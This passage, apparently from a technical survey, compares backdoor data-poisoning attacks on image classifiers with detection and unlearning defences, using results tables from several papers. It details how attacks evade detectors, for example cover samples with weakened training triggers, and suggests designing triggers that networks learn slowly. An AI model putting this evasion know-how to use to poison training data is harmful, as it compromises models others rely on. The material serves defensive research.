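| Blend | yes | 100% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic | yes | 100% | 18.5% |
| CL (clean-label) | yes | 99.8% | 0% |
| DFST (feature-space) | yes | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| SIG | no | 99.5% | 0.1% |
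| FC | no | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| LBA | no | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The three attacks that the network learned slowly were among the easiest to remove, while Blend and Dynamic, which it learned within two epochs, kept success rates of 16% and 18%. If the defence's success depended only on the speed signal, the slow attacks should have been the hardest to remove. The final success rate also depends on the unlearning step, so it is poor evidence of how early the network learned a trigger. The paper suggests that Blend may be difficult to remove because its pattern mixes with the background, but SIG's pattern does too, and the defence removed SIG almost completely on CIFAR-10.

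The defence also worked at other poisoning rates in the paper's own tests. At 1% poisoning, it reduced the success rates of six attacks to between 0% and 13%. At 50%, it reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 5% and 27%. It failed at 70%, where Blend and Dynamic still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

### A successful backdoor can be slow

Wu and colleagues later measured loss curves for BadNets, Blend and SIG at several poisoning rates and, for Blend and SIG, several trigger strengths. In most runs, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on benign samples, and it fell even faster with more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger.

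BadNets, which uses the oldest and simplest trigger, was the exception. In some runs, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the benign loss, although the attack eventually reached a high success rate. This contradicts the argument that a successful attack must be fast to learn.

Wu and colleagues suspect data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images in each epoch so that the network doesn't memorise them. One common method adds a four-pixel border and crops the image back to its original size at a random position. If the trigger is a 3×3 square in the very corner of a CIFAR-10 image, the crop removes it completely about 40% of the time and leaves all nine pixels visible only 31% of the time. A poisoned cat image that loses its square is an ordinary cat image with the wrong label, so its loss will be high. Blend and SIG triggers cover the whole image, so cropping removes much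 less of their pattern.

Under this explanation, the network could learn the square quickly whenever it is visible, but the average loss on poisoned samples would stay high because the square is often missing. The training procedure would then explain the slow curve more than the trigger does.

A difference in augmentation would also reconcile the two sets of results. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* recorded its curves without augmentation, because augmentation weakens backdoors, and its defence doesn't use augmentation until it has isolated the suspicious samples. A defender controls training and can do the same. But Wu and colleagues offer augmentation only as a possible reason, and they also used a different network, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

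An earlier result points the other way. Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) acknowledges this result but discounts it because the study covered only simple BadNets attacks. Given the later curves, that looks like a reason to treat BadNets separately rather than set the result aside.

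### Clean-label attacks and low poisoning rates

Learning speed can also single out the wrong images. Wu and colleagues ran anti-backdoor learning against the clean-label attack (CL in the table above). At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, but at 5% none were.

The 500 images with the lowest losses were all benign, whereas a random selection of 500 at the lower poisoning rate would have contained about 25 poisoned images. The defence therefore unlearned only benign images and left the backdoor in place.

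Wu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller gap in the loss when there are fewer poisoned samples. The composition of the target class probably matters too. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 airplanes, which is 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attack targeting that class at a 10% poisoning rate adds the trigger to every airplane. The trigger then predicts the label perfectly, and the network can classify these images without learning benign features such as wings. At 5%, half the airplanes have no trigger, so the network has to learn benign features to classify them. This attack also adds noise to the poisoned images to make their benign features harder to use, which could keep their loss high until the network has learned the trigger.

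Later tests of anti-backdoor learning on other networks and newer attacks gave mixed results. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The success rate of BadNets fell to 0.7%, but that of Dynamic stayed at 94%, and the average over ten attacks was 28%. SIG fell to 6% on CIFAR-10 but remained at 98% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each. SIG is a clean-label attack, so it can poison at most one class, or 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set. Its high success rate there fits the pattern that Wu and colleagues found. The 1% limit can't be the whole explanation, because DUBA, a stealthy attack that changes labels and so avoids the limit, also kept a success rate of 95% on CIFAR-100.

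The two papers also report different losses of accuracy when the defence is used on unpoisoned data. On clean CIFAR-10, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports a benign accuracy of 88.4% with the defence and 89.1% with ordinary training. The 2026 paper, which proposes a competing defence, reports 70.4% and 91.2% for the same type of network. Some loss is plausible because the defence always isolates 1% of the images and unlearns them, but a drop of 21 points may partly reflect settings that suited the original experiments better.

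### DLP: ranking images by certainty

Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, use the same early signal but measure it differently. They train for ten epochs in the ordinary way and then compute the entropy of the network's prediction for each image,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to label i. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and about 3.3 when it gives ten labels equal probability. The loss depends on whether the network agrees with the label in the dataset, while entropy measures only how certain the network is.

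DLP treats the 1% of images with the lowest entropy as poisoned and the highest-entropy images from each class as benign. Ying and Wu report that this finds poisoned samples more accurately than ranking by training loss under all five attacks they tried.

The intermediate results are good evidence about learning order. After the ten epochs, all five attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 test images, while benign accuracy was only 69% to 78%. For SIG and the CL attack, the success rate on test images is more informative than the training loss, because a network that classifies a marked cat as an airplane must be responding to the trigger.

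For the next 20 epochs, DLP raises the loss on the images it treats as poisoned. This cut the attack success rate to below 0.1%, but benign accuracy also fell, to between 46% and 71%. DLP then restores accuracy with semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It keeps the labels of only the images it selected as benign and discards all other labels, including most of the attacker's. Benign accuracy rose to between 92% and 93%, and no attack succeeded more than 0.31% of the time.

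Discarding the labels removes the direct link between trigger and target, but that alone wasn't enough. When Ying and Wu skipped the unlearning stage, the attack success rate hardly fell. This is probably because semi-supervised learning relies on the network's own predictions for unlabelled images, and after ten epochs the network already predicts "airplane" for the triggered ones.

The number of isolated samples also matters. At a 10% poisoning rate, isolating 0.1% of the images instead of 1% left BadNets with a success rate of 34%. All of these experiments used a single target label. Ying and Wu acknowledge that DLP hardly helps against attacks with several targets, because those attacks don't produce the difference in learning behaviour.

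### A decoy for the easiest features

In August 2026, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* proposed a defence that uses the early signal without ranking any images. It trains a shallow shortcut branch alongside the main network, running from the pixels to the final classification layer. If the trigger is the easiest thing to learn, the shallow branch should learn it first, and the defender can discard that branch after training.

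A preliminary test on CIFAR-10 supported this. Both branches were trained together under five attacks, and their predictions were averaged. During the first few epochs, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and lower benign accuracy than the main network. So a small network with little capacity for benign features can still learn a trigger.

Without further measures, the main network eventually learned the backdoor too, and the average attack success rate after training was 91%. The defence therefore adds loss terms that push the features and predictions of the two branches apart. Other terms keep the shallow branch close to what it learned in the previous epoch and keep the main network away from it.

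The defence also changes how much each branch contributes to the combined prediction. The weight of the main network on an image is

H_main / (H_main + H_shallow)

where the two values are the entropies of the branches' predictions. When the shallow branch is certain and the main network isn't, the main network gets most of the weight and therefore most of the training signal. This lets it learn the easy benign images that the shallow branch picked up first. It would also expose the main network to the trigger, which is why the defence needs the other terms as well.

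With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 95% to 0.4%, and no attack had a success rate above 1.9%. Average benign accuracy was 93.4%, about one percentage point lower than without a defence.

The size of the shallow branch made almost no difference for BadNets and Blend, whose triggers are the same in every image. It made a large difference for WaNet and Dynamic, which both use cover samples:

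| Shallow branch | Success, BadNets | Success, WaNet | Success, Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| Two blocks (default) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Three blocks | 0% | 80% | 65% |

A branch that is too small doesn't reliably learn these triggers. A larger one learns Dynamic's trigger quickly but also becomes more certain of its predictions, which gives poisoned samples more weight in the main network's training. The paper recommends sizing the branch in proportion to the main network and adjusting it for new attacks. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so can't tell whether an adjustment is needed. Simple branches clearly learn fixed triggers first, but for triggers that vary between images and come with cover samples, the defence succeeded only with a well-chosen branch.

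### Networks that already know the benign task

All the loss curves above come from networks trained from random initial weights. Fine-tuning a network already trained on clean data can change the order of learning. If the network already recognises the classes, its loss on benign images is low from the start, while its loss on a cat image with the trigger and the label "airplane" is high until it learns the trigger. A detector that isolates the samples with the lowest losses in the first few epochs would then mostly select benign images.

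*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested its defence against BadNets triggers on ImageNet classifiers of three sizes. At a 1% poisoning rate, the two smaller networks hardly learned the backdoor, with attack success rates below 0.2%, while the largest reached 97%. At 10%, all three exceeded 97%. The defence reduced the success rate of every successful attack to 1.3% or less.

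It can work here because the main network already classifies benign images well, so the new branch mainly has the poisoned samples left to learn. The trigger is still easy to learn once there are enough examples, but the network no longer learns it first.

### Triggers designed to be learned slowly

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to remove the difference in learning speed that they rely on. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* left open whether this could be done by supplying data alone. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested triggers optimised on a substitute network to keep that network uncertain about the poisoned samples for longer. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0%.

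The paper attributes this to the optimised triggers transferring poorly. The network on which the attacker optimised them learns them slowly, but the victim trains a new network starting from different random values, and the triggers are less effective on it.

How much credit the defence deserves depends on which network produced the 99.99%. Benign accuracy was 88.2% in the undefended case, while the same type of network reached 93.5% to 95.1% under the paper's ten ordinary attacks and 94.5% in this test with the defence in place. The low figure suggests that the 99.99% came from the substitute network, which trained for only ten epochs while the attacker optimised the triggers. If so, the attack might have failed on a newly trained network even without a defence. Measuring the attack success rate on a new, undefended network would show whether it does.

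The paper also tests triggers optimised to suppress learning in the shallow branch. They worked on the network used for the optimisation, where the attack success rate was only 56% for the branch and 99.8% for the main network. When the defence trained a new network on the same poisoned data, the shallow branch learned the poisoned samples first, and the final attack success rate was 0.01%. This supports the explanation that slow learning on one network doesn't transfer to a newly trained one.

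Neither test therefore shows what would happen with a trigger that every network learns slowly. The BadNets runs with augmentation suggest that such a trigger can be simple. A small patch that random crops often remove may be enough, as long as the defender leaves augmentation on while looking for poisoned samples.

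## Detectors that rely on the trigger overriding the rest of the image

A defender who didn't monitor the first epochs of training can still examine the trained network. In the scoring model from earlier, the trigger's 10 points for "airplane" outweighed the 5 that a cat's own features gave to "cat". The defender could therefore change or remove much of a cat image that contains the trigger without affecting the network's answer, which isn't true of a cat image without the trigger.

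Several detectors look for this difference by letting an ordinary network learn the backdoor and then searching for images whose labels depend on very little of the image. They measure this dependence in different ways, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

### Small decisive regions

SentiNet looks for the part of the image that decides the prediction. It uses Grad-CAM, which traces a label's score back to a convolutional layer and draws a heat map of the areas that contributed most. The heat map should cover much of the animal for an unmarked cat, but shrink to the corner with the white square for a marked cat labelled "airplane". SentiNet treats small, highly concentrated regions as likely triggers. Hou and colleagues saw this pattern in an all-to-one BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, where the highlighted region surrounded the trigger and was much smaller than the one for the corresponding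 benign image.

Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. It learns a mask that gives each pixel a weight, and tries to keep the total weight low while leaving the network's output nearly unchanged. That total is the image's score, and an abnormally low score is suspicious. If the nine pixels of the white square are enough for the network to predict "airplane", the mask can drop nearly all of the other 1,015. The pixels it keeps don't have to be next to each other, so the method could in principle also catch a trigger that is spread across the image.

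Tests of SentiNet show how much it depends on the trigger's shape. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran it on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 5%. It found every poisoned image under BadNets and Trojan, which use patches, but only 2.2% under Blend and 2.3% under WaNet, less than the 5% that flagging images at random would have found. It also found just 2% under the clean-label attack, which does use a patch. A possible reason is that the poisoned images in that attack are correctly labeled as airplanes, so the airplane itself also supports the prediction and enlarges the highlighted region.

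The results for Cognitive Distillation are harder to explain. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method flagged 78% of poisoned images under BadNets, but also 44% of benign ones. Under ISSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from image to image, it flagged 91% of poisoned images and only 4% of benign ones. A plain patch should give the smallest masks of all, so BadNets should have been easier to detect than ISSBA. Under WaNet, the method flagged 87% of poisoned images and 80% of benign ones, hardly better than flagging at random. A badly placed cut-off could explain some of these false positives, but a defender has to choose the cut-off without knowing which images are poisoned.

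### Predictions that survive amplification

*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all the pixel values of an image by several different factors and asks the network to classify each copy. The score is

(number of copies that keep the original predicted label) / (number of copies)

and a high score means that the image is suspicious. In a small test on traffic signs, *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) used a cut-off of 0.5.

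Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and higher values are clipped to 1. Multiplying by 5 turns every pixel above 0.2 fully bright, which wipes out most of the detail in a cat's fur. The white square is already at 1 and doesn't change. If the model still classifies four out of five scaled copies of the marked cat as "airplane", the score is 0.8. But the square loses contrast when the pixels around it turn white, so even a simple patch may not work at every factor.

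The method was designed to screen inputs to a model that someone else has trained. It needs only the model's predicted labels. One version uses no benign images, and another uses a few from each class. To screen a training set instead, the defender first trains a network on the set and then scores the same images.

SCALE-UP amplifies the whole image, but pixel values have a maximum and some predictions barely change under amplification. MSPC tries to fix both weaknesses by optimising a mask that selects which pixels to amplify.

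IBD-PSC changes the network instead of the image. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which brings the signals inside a layer to a common scale and then multiplies them by learned weights. IBD-PSC enlarges these weights, which have no upper limit, and checks whether the network still predicts the original label with confidence. A strong response to a trigger should persist under this amplification better than a response that balances many benign features. Unlike the basic version of SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC needs some benign images.

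### Training the network to misread benign features

Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues proposed, tests the assumption more directly. It makes the benign features useless for predicting labels and then checks which training images the network still classifies as labelled. The defender needs a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the default setting for CIFAR-10, but doesn't need their true labels because a network trained on the suspect data can predict them well enough.

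Starting from that network, each training step combines a batch of suspect images with a "confusion batch" of clean images that carry random wrong labels. The loss is

[(loss on the suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · (loss on the confusion batch)] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the confusion batch counts for more. The wrong labels change at every step, which stops the network from simply memorising them. Cat features now come with every label except "cat", and the network stops classifying benign cats correctly. The white square never appears in the confusion batch, so its link to "airplane" survives.

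The detector treats an image as suspicious if the network's prediction matches its label in the dataset, which would normally be a sign of a good fit. Always leaving out the true label helps because it lowers the share of benign images that match to below the one in ten expected from random guessing.

The defender repeats the process over several rounds, dropping the images with the highest loss each time, so poisoned images make up a growing share of what remains. The defender also uses a statistical test on the activations to find classes that seem to contain two kinds of image, and screens only those classes. This avoids false positives in the other classes, but makes the defense partly dependent on clustering again.

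Confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned images under each of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks in the paper, with false positive rates of 3.5% or less. With only 250 clean images, the false positive rate rose to as much as 21%. The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to these networks being harder to train.

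If a network passes this test for a marked image, it can get the label from the trigger alone. The method therefore works only against attacks in which the trigger alone determines the label, which excludes all-to-all attacks.

### A separate cluster in the last hidden layer

For each label, activation clustering splits the images' last-layer activations into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned. A class without poisoned images should form one group with no natural split.

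*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why poisoned and benign images might separate in a network's latent space. To classify a cat with a trigger as an airplane, the network may need a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh the cat's features, and that signal appears only in poisoned images. The network may also learn the backdoor as a separate task, unrelated to recognising airplanes, and so have no reason to represent the two groups alike. Both reasons depend on the trigger being enough by itself to produce the airplane label.

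The size rule also assumes that the attacker poisons relatively few images. With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 real airplanes, it is reasonable to suspect the smaller cluster. At higher poisoning rates the rule can fail, as it probably did in the next set of tests.

### How five detectors perform on all-to-one attacks

Hou and colleagues compared five of these detectors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They used a ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 10% and, for attacks that use cover samples, a cover rate of 20%. On CIFAR-10, this means 5,000 poisoned images and up to 10,000 cover samples. They chose these rates so that the attacks would succeed reliably. The target was always class 0 (airplane in CIFAR-10).

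The true positive rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Activation clustering | SCALE-UP | MSPC | IBD-PSC | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IAD | 99.5% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 90.4% | 26.3% | 55.1% | 99.98% | 98.4% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
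| SIBA | 99.8% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

IAD is the attack called Dynamic in the earlier tests, SIBA uses a trigger that changes few pixels, and "label-consistent" is another name for the clean-label attack CL. In 35 of the 40 cases, the detector found more than 90% of the poisoned images. Looking for predictions that depend on very little of the image therefore usually works against attacks with one target label.

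These detectors can also flag many benign images, though. SCALE-UP's false positive rate was between 15% and 32%. Under BadNets, it removed about 8,700 benign images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones, and it flagged 31% of a dataset with no poisoned images. MSPC flagged between 10% and 19% of benign images under the eight attacks, and the other three detectors flagged no more than 10%.

A true positive rate near 100% also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. SCALE-UP missed only 73 of the 5,000 images poisoned by Blend, but a network retrained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 91%. MSPC missed 100 images under IAD and 99 under ISSBA, but the success rate after retraining was 97% for IAD and 0.2% for ISSBA. So the number of missed images a defender can tolerate depends on the trigger.

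### Why two detectors found none of the label-consistent samples

The two zeros in the last row are probably due more to the test than to the attack. At a 10% poisoning rate, this attack marks every airplane in the training set. Benign accuracy supports this explanation, since it was 84.2% under this attack and at least 92.5% under the other seven. That gap is roughly the loss to expect from a network that has never seen an unmarked airplane.

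Activation clustering then has no benign airplanes to separate from the poisoned ones. Confusion training flagged no images under this attack, perhaps for the same reason, since it screens only classes that seem to contain two kinds of image. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it found 100% of the samples poisoned by the clean-label attack. They used low poisoning rates, roughly the lowest at which each attack still worked well.

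High poisoning rates can also undermine activation clustering when the target class contains benign images. At a rate of 10%, poisoned images make up about half of the images labelled "airplane" in CIFAR-10, so either group could form the smaller cluster. In the Tiny-ImageNet tests, the target class contained 10,000 poisoned images and at most 500 benign ones, so even with perfect clustering, a defender who removed the smaller cluster would remove the benign images. Activation clustering found 0% of the images poisoned by BadNets and Trojan in those tests.

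Yuan and colleagues report even worse results for activation clustering on CIFAR-10, where it detected 0% of the poisoned images under all ten attacks with a single target label, including BadNets. Their scores imply that the poisoning rate was also 10%. The method found some poisoned images only under two all-to-all attacks, which spread these images over ten classes, so that they are a minority in each.

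The size rule doesn't explain everything. Qi and colleagues tested Blend with only 150 poisoned images, and activation clustering found none of them. SPECTRE, which applies more careful statistics to the same kind of activations, found 96%, so the poisoned and benign images were separable and activation clustering missed the separation. In the confusion-training experiments, activation clustering found an average of 66% under Blend over three runs, but the spread between runs suggests that it found about 98% in two of them and nothing in the third. A zero from this detector is therefore weak evidence that the poisoned images had mixed with the benign ones.

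### Why WaNet escapes SCALE-UP

Against WaNet, SCALE-UP flagged a smaller share of poisoned images (26%) than of benign ones (31%). On Tiny-ImageNet, SCALE-UP and MSPC detected almost none of WaNet's poisoned images.

Results from the other detectors show that a network can recognise WaNet's warp without help from benign features. IBD-PSC found 99.98% of the attack's poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and confusion training found 98.4%, so the network could still produce the target label after losing the benign features.

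A better explanation is that SCALE-UP damages the trigger. WaNet's warp shows only in an image's lines and textures, which disappear when SCALE-UP pushes most pixels to their maximum value. A white-square trigger has no such details to lose. IBD-PSC amplifies signals inside the network instead, so it leaves the warp intact.

WaNet's cover samples probably contribute as well, by narrowing the range of warps that the network responds to. But cover samples alone don't defeat these detectors, since IAD also uses them and SCALE-UP and MSPC found at least 98% of its poisoned images.

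### How cover samples weaken the link between trigger and label

The cover samples in WaNet and IAD carry a pattern that differs from the real trigger, so a precise enough network can tell the two apart. Qi and colleagues designed a harsher version in their work on latent separability. The attacker adds the same kind of trigger to a set of images, labels some of them "airplane", and leaves the correct label on the rest. They call the second group regularisation samples.

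Suppose, in the scoring model, that half of the marked cats have the label "airplane" and half have the label "cat". If the trigger adds 10 points to "airplane", the network fits the first half very well and the second half very badly. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of about 50%. This happens when the trigger adds about 5 points, which matches what the cat's features add to "cat", so the trigger no longer overrides the rest of the image. To reduce the loss further, the network has to combine the trigger with benign features that happen to separate the two halves.

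This also hurts the attacker, who wants "airplane" every time. Qi and colleagues avoid this by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. In the scoring model, a test-time trigger twice as strong as the training version adds 10 points, so a marked test image is classified as "airplane" with a probability of about 99%.

The Adaptive-Blend attack divides the Blend pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them, at reduced strength, to each training image. At test time, the attacker applies the whole pattern at normal strength. Using different pieces on different images should also keep the poisoned samples from forming a tight cluster. Adaptive-Patch applies the same idea to four small patches, with two cover samples for every poisoned one.

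With 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend had an attack success rate of 76.5% and Adaptive-Patch one of 97.5%. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in either attack. SPECTRE, which found at least 96% under six ordinary attacks, found 6.9% and 0%. Varying the number of cover samples in Adaptive-Blend shows the trade-off:

| Cover samples | Attack success rate, no defence | Poisoned images that SPECTRE found |
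|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

The weaker training triggers matter too. When the attack used cover samples but kept the same unweakened trigger in training and testing, its success rate was only 52%, and SPECTRE found 28% of the poisoned images. Poisoning fewer images isn't enough by itself to avoid detection, since SPECTRE still found 84% of them under ordinary Blend with just 50 poisoned images. The detectors did much better when the attack used around 1,000 poisoned images, because the trigger was then common enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it despite the cover samples.

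Qi and colleagues present these attacks as counterexamples to the assumption that poisoned and benign images always separate in the last hidden layer, but they do not claim to have removed the separation completely. When they used knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best dividing line, the two groups were much closer together than under ordinary attacks but still differed.

The distance between the groups also depends on the network, which the defender chooses. The results above come from a small ResNet-20 with about 270,000 parameters. In the confusion-training experiments, Qi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and saw a much stronger separation under Adaptive-Blend. SPECTRE then found 90% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but it found none on the traffic signs of GTSRB with the same type of network, so a larger network doesn't always help.

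Confusion training found 96% of the images poisoned by Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB. So cover samples can hide a backdoor from a method that inspects activations, while the trigger still helps predict the attacker's label. Once confusion training has disrupted the benign features, even a weakened trigger is the best remaining predictor of that label.

### Do backdoors tolerate more noise than the main task?

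SCALE-UP and similar detectors rely on triggered predictions being unusually stable. Zhu, Tang and colleagues found in *Gradient Shaping* that backdoors often tolerate more noise on the trigger than the main task tolerates on its own features. They attribute this to the simple shapes of most triggers. They measure a backdoor's tolerance as the smallest change within the trigger area that alters the prediction, averaged over many images.

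Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it generally detected backdoors with a larger tolerance more easily, and tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance. This makes sense because a rough reconstruction of the trigger can still activate a backdoor with a large tolerance.

But a backdoor can succeed without tolerating noise in its trigger. Zhu and colleagues add cover samples to the training set, in this case images with a noisy version of the trigger and the correct label. These teach the network to respond only when the trigger is nearly exact. The attacker only has to supply data, and Zhu and colleagues report that the backdoor stays just as effective. Noise tolerance is therefore common in backdoor attacks but not necessary, and a detector that relies on it is vulnerable to any attacker who knows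 this.

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts backdoors by how well they withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to mislead the network. Each perturbation was computed in five steps and could change a pixel by at most 2/255 of the full range. Images with BadNets and Trojan patches mostly kept the attacker's label, but images poisoned by Blend, WaNet and ISSBA lost it about as easily as benign images lost theirs.

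Zhao and Wressnegger explain that the triggers in the second group are fragile because they are subtly entangled with benign features. Fragility alone doesn't establish entanglement, because a faint trigger may be fragile only because a faint change is enough to cancel it. The result for a detector based on perturbation is the same either way, but only entanglement would mean that the network needs more than the trigger. Confusion training, which can work only if the network doesn't need the benign features, found 100% of the Blend images and 98% of the WaNet images in Hou and colleagues' tests.

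Their defence removes the images that resist perturbation, including those with patch triggers, and then trains on the rest with adversarial perturbations added. This training suppresses the fragile triggers without identifying the images that carry them.

There is also direct evidence against the idea that poisoned images are generally more stable. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, rotated and distorted training images and measured how far their features moved:

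‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

where f gives the features of an image and τ is the transformation. Poisoned images moved further than benign ones, and many ended up near images of their original class. Chen and colleagues therefore flag the 5% of images that move the most, and report that nearly all of the flagged images were poisoned in most of their tests.

The same backdoor can be caught by SCALE-UP, which flags images whose predicted labels are too stable when the image is altered, and by this method, which flags images whose labels change too easily. Brightening a picture leaves a white square white, so the label stays the same. Rotating the picture moves and tilts the square, and a network that has overfitted to the exact trigger no longer responds to it, which leaves only the cat features to determine the label of a marked cat. In both cases the original prediction depended on the trigger alone,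 so whether the label changes depends on whether the alteration preserves the trigger. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't be sure in advance which will happen.

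## All-to-all attacks, where the label depends on the trigger and the image's class

In an all-to-all attack, a network cannot predict the label from the white square alone, because the label also depends on the image's class.

### OR and XOR

Two classes, 0 and 1, are enough to show why this rule is harder. The labels in the training set are then:

| Image | All-to-one, target 1 | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
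| Class 0, unmarked | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1, unmarked | 1 | 1 |
| Class 0, marked | 1 | 1 |
| Class 1, marked | 1 | 0 |

The all-to-one labels follow the logical function OR, where the label is 1 if the image belongs to class 1, carries the trigger, or both. The all-to-all labels follow XOR ("exclusive or"), where the label is 1 if exactly one of these is true. Under OR, the trigger always pushes the answer towards 1. Under XOR, it has to push class 0 images towards 1 and class 1 images towards 0, which no weighted sum of the two inputs can do.

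The additive score model from earlier, in which an image of class c gives label j the score a(j, c) + b(j)·t, has the same problem with any number of classes. To classify unmarked images correctly, the model must score the true class above the next one:

a(c, c) > a(c + 1, c)

For the attack to work, the trigger must reverse that order:

a(c + 1, c) + b(c + 1) > a(c, c) + b(c)

Together, these give

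b(c + 1) − b(c) > a(c, c) − a(c + 1, c) > 0

So the trigger must raise the score of "automobile" more than that of "airplane", the score of "bird" more than that of "automobile", and so on up to "truck". Because marked trucks become airplanes, it must also raise the score of "airplane" more than that of "truck". These conditions cannot all hold. Each difference b(c + 1) − b(c) would have to be positive, but the differences around the cycle add up to zero, because each b is added once and subtracted once.

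The contradiction arises under any rule that relabels every class as another class, not only under a shift by one. Following the rule from class to class eventually leads back to a class already visited, because the number of classes is finite, and the same argument applies to that loop. An all-to-one attack avoids the contradiction because marked airplanes keep the label "airplane".

The proof is only an illustration for deep networks, because a network with a hidden layer can compute XOR. A deep network can form an internal feature for "marked cat" and link it to "deer". But the proof does rule out the simple solution from the all-to-one case, where one number was enough for the whole attack. The network has to combine the trigger with the class somewhere, and only experiments can show how long it takes to learn to do so.

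### How much the trigger helps on its own

The model also roughly predicts the loss curves. Suppose a network detects the square perfectly but can't yet tell the classes apart. If the marked images are spread evenly over X target labels, the best it can do is give each of those labels a probability of 1/X, for a loss of ln X. That is 0 for one target label, 0.69 for two, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten.

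An untrained network has a loss of about 2.30 on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing evenly among the ten labels. With ten target labels, detecting the square doesn't lower this loss until the network can also tell some of the classes apart. The gradients for b(airplane) also cancel, because one marked image in ten pushes it up by 0.9 and the other nine each push it down by 0.1.

This is a weak reason to expect that the network might detect the trigger itself later in an all-to-all attack, as well as learning the full rule later. It is weak because some of a real network's early filters may respond to a bright square whether or not that helps predict the labels.

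The next stage of training should make the poisoned samples look even harder. If the network recognises cats with 94% confidence and ignores the square, it gives "deer" a probability of about 0.6% on a marked cat. The loss on that image is 5.1, more than twice what it was at the start of training.

### From one target label to ten

Wang and colleagues tested how the number of target labels affects the attack and six defences. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the white-square trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, using 1, 2, 5, 8 or 10 target labels. With 10 target labels, they mapped each class to the next one, and with 2, 5 or 8 they chose the mapping at random.

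The early loss curves behaved much as the model predicts. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned samples fell rapidly only at X = 1. As X grew, it was no longer so far below the loss on clean samples, and at X = 10 it was higher. They also enlarged the batch-normalisation weights in more and more layers, as IBD-PSC does. The network kept giving poisoned images the attacker's label only at X = 1. At every larger X, its accuracy on those labels fell quickly.

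Four of the six defences are familiar: anti-backdoor learning, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and Neural Cleanse. V&B (*The Victim and the Beneficiary*) also relies on poisoned samples being learned early. Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor has its own neurons and tries to remove them. Here it used 10,000 clean images to prune 20% of the channels in one layer. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect suspicious images, so Wang and colleagues used each to select 1% of the training set and then applied anti-backdoor learning's unlearning step.

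The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows. Each entry is the mean of five runs.

| Defence | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 8 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 2.0 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| V&B | 0.7 | 4.6 | 58.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6 | 5.9 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 72.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
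| Neural Cleanse | 6.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
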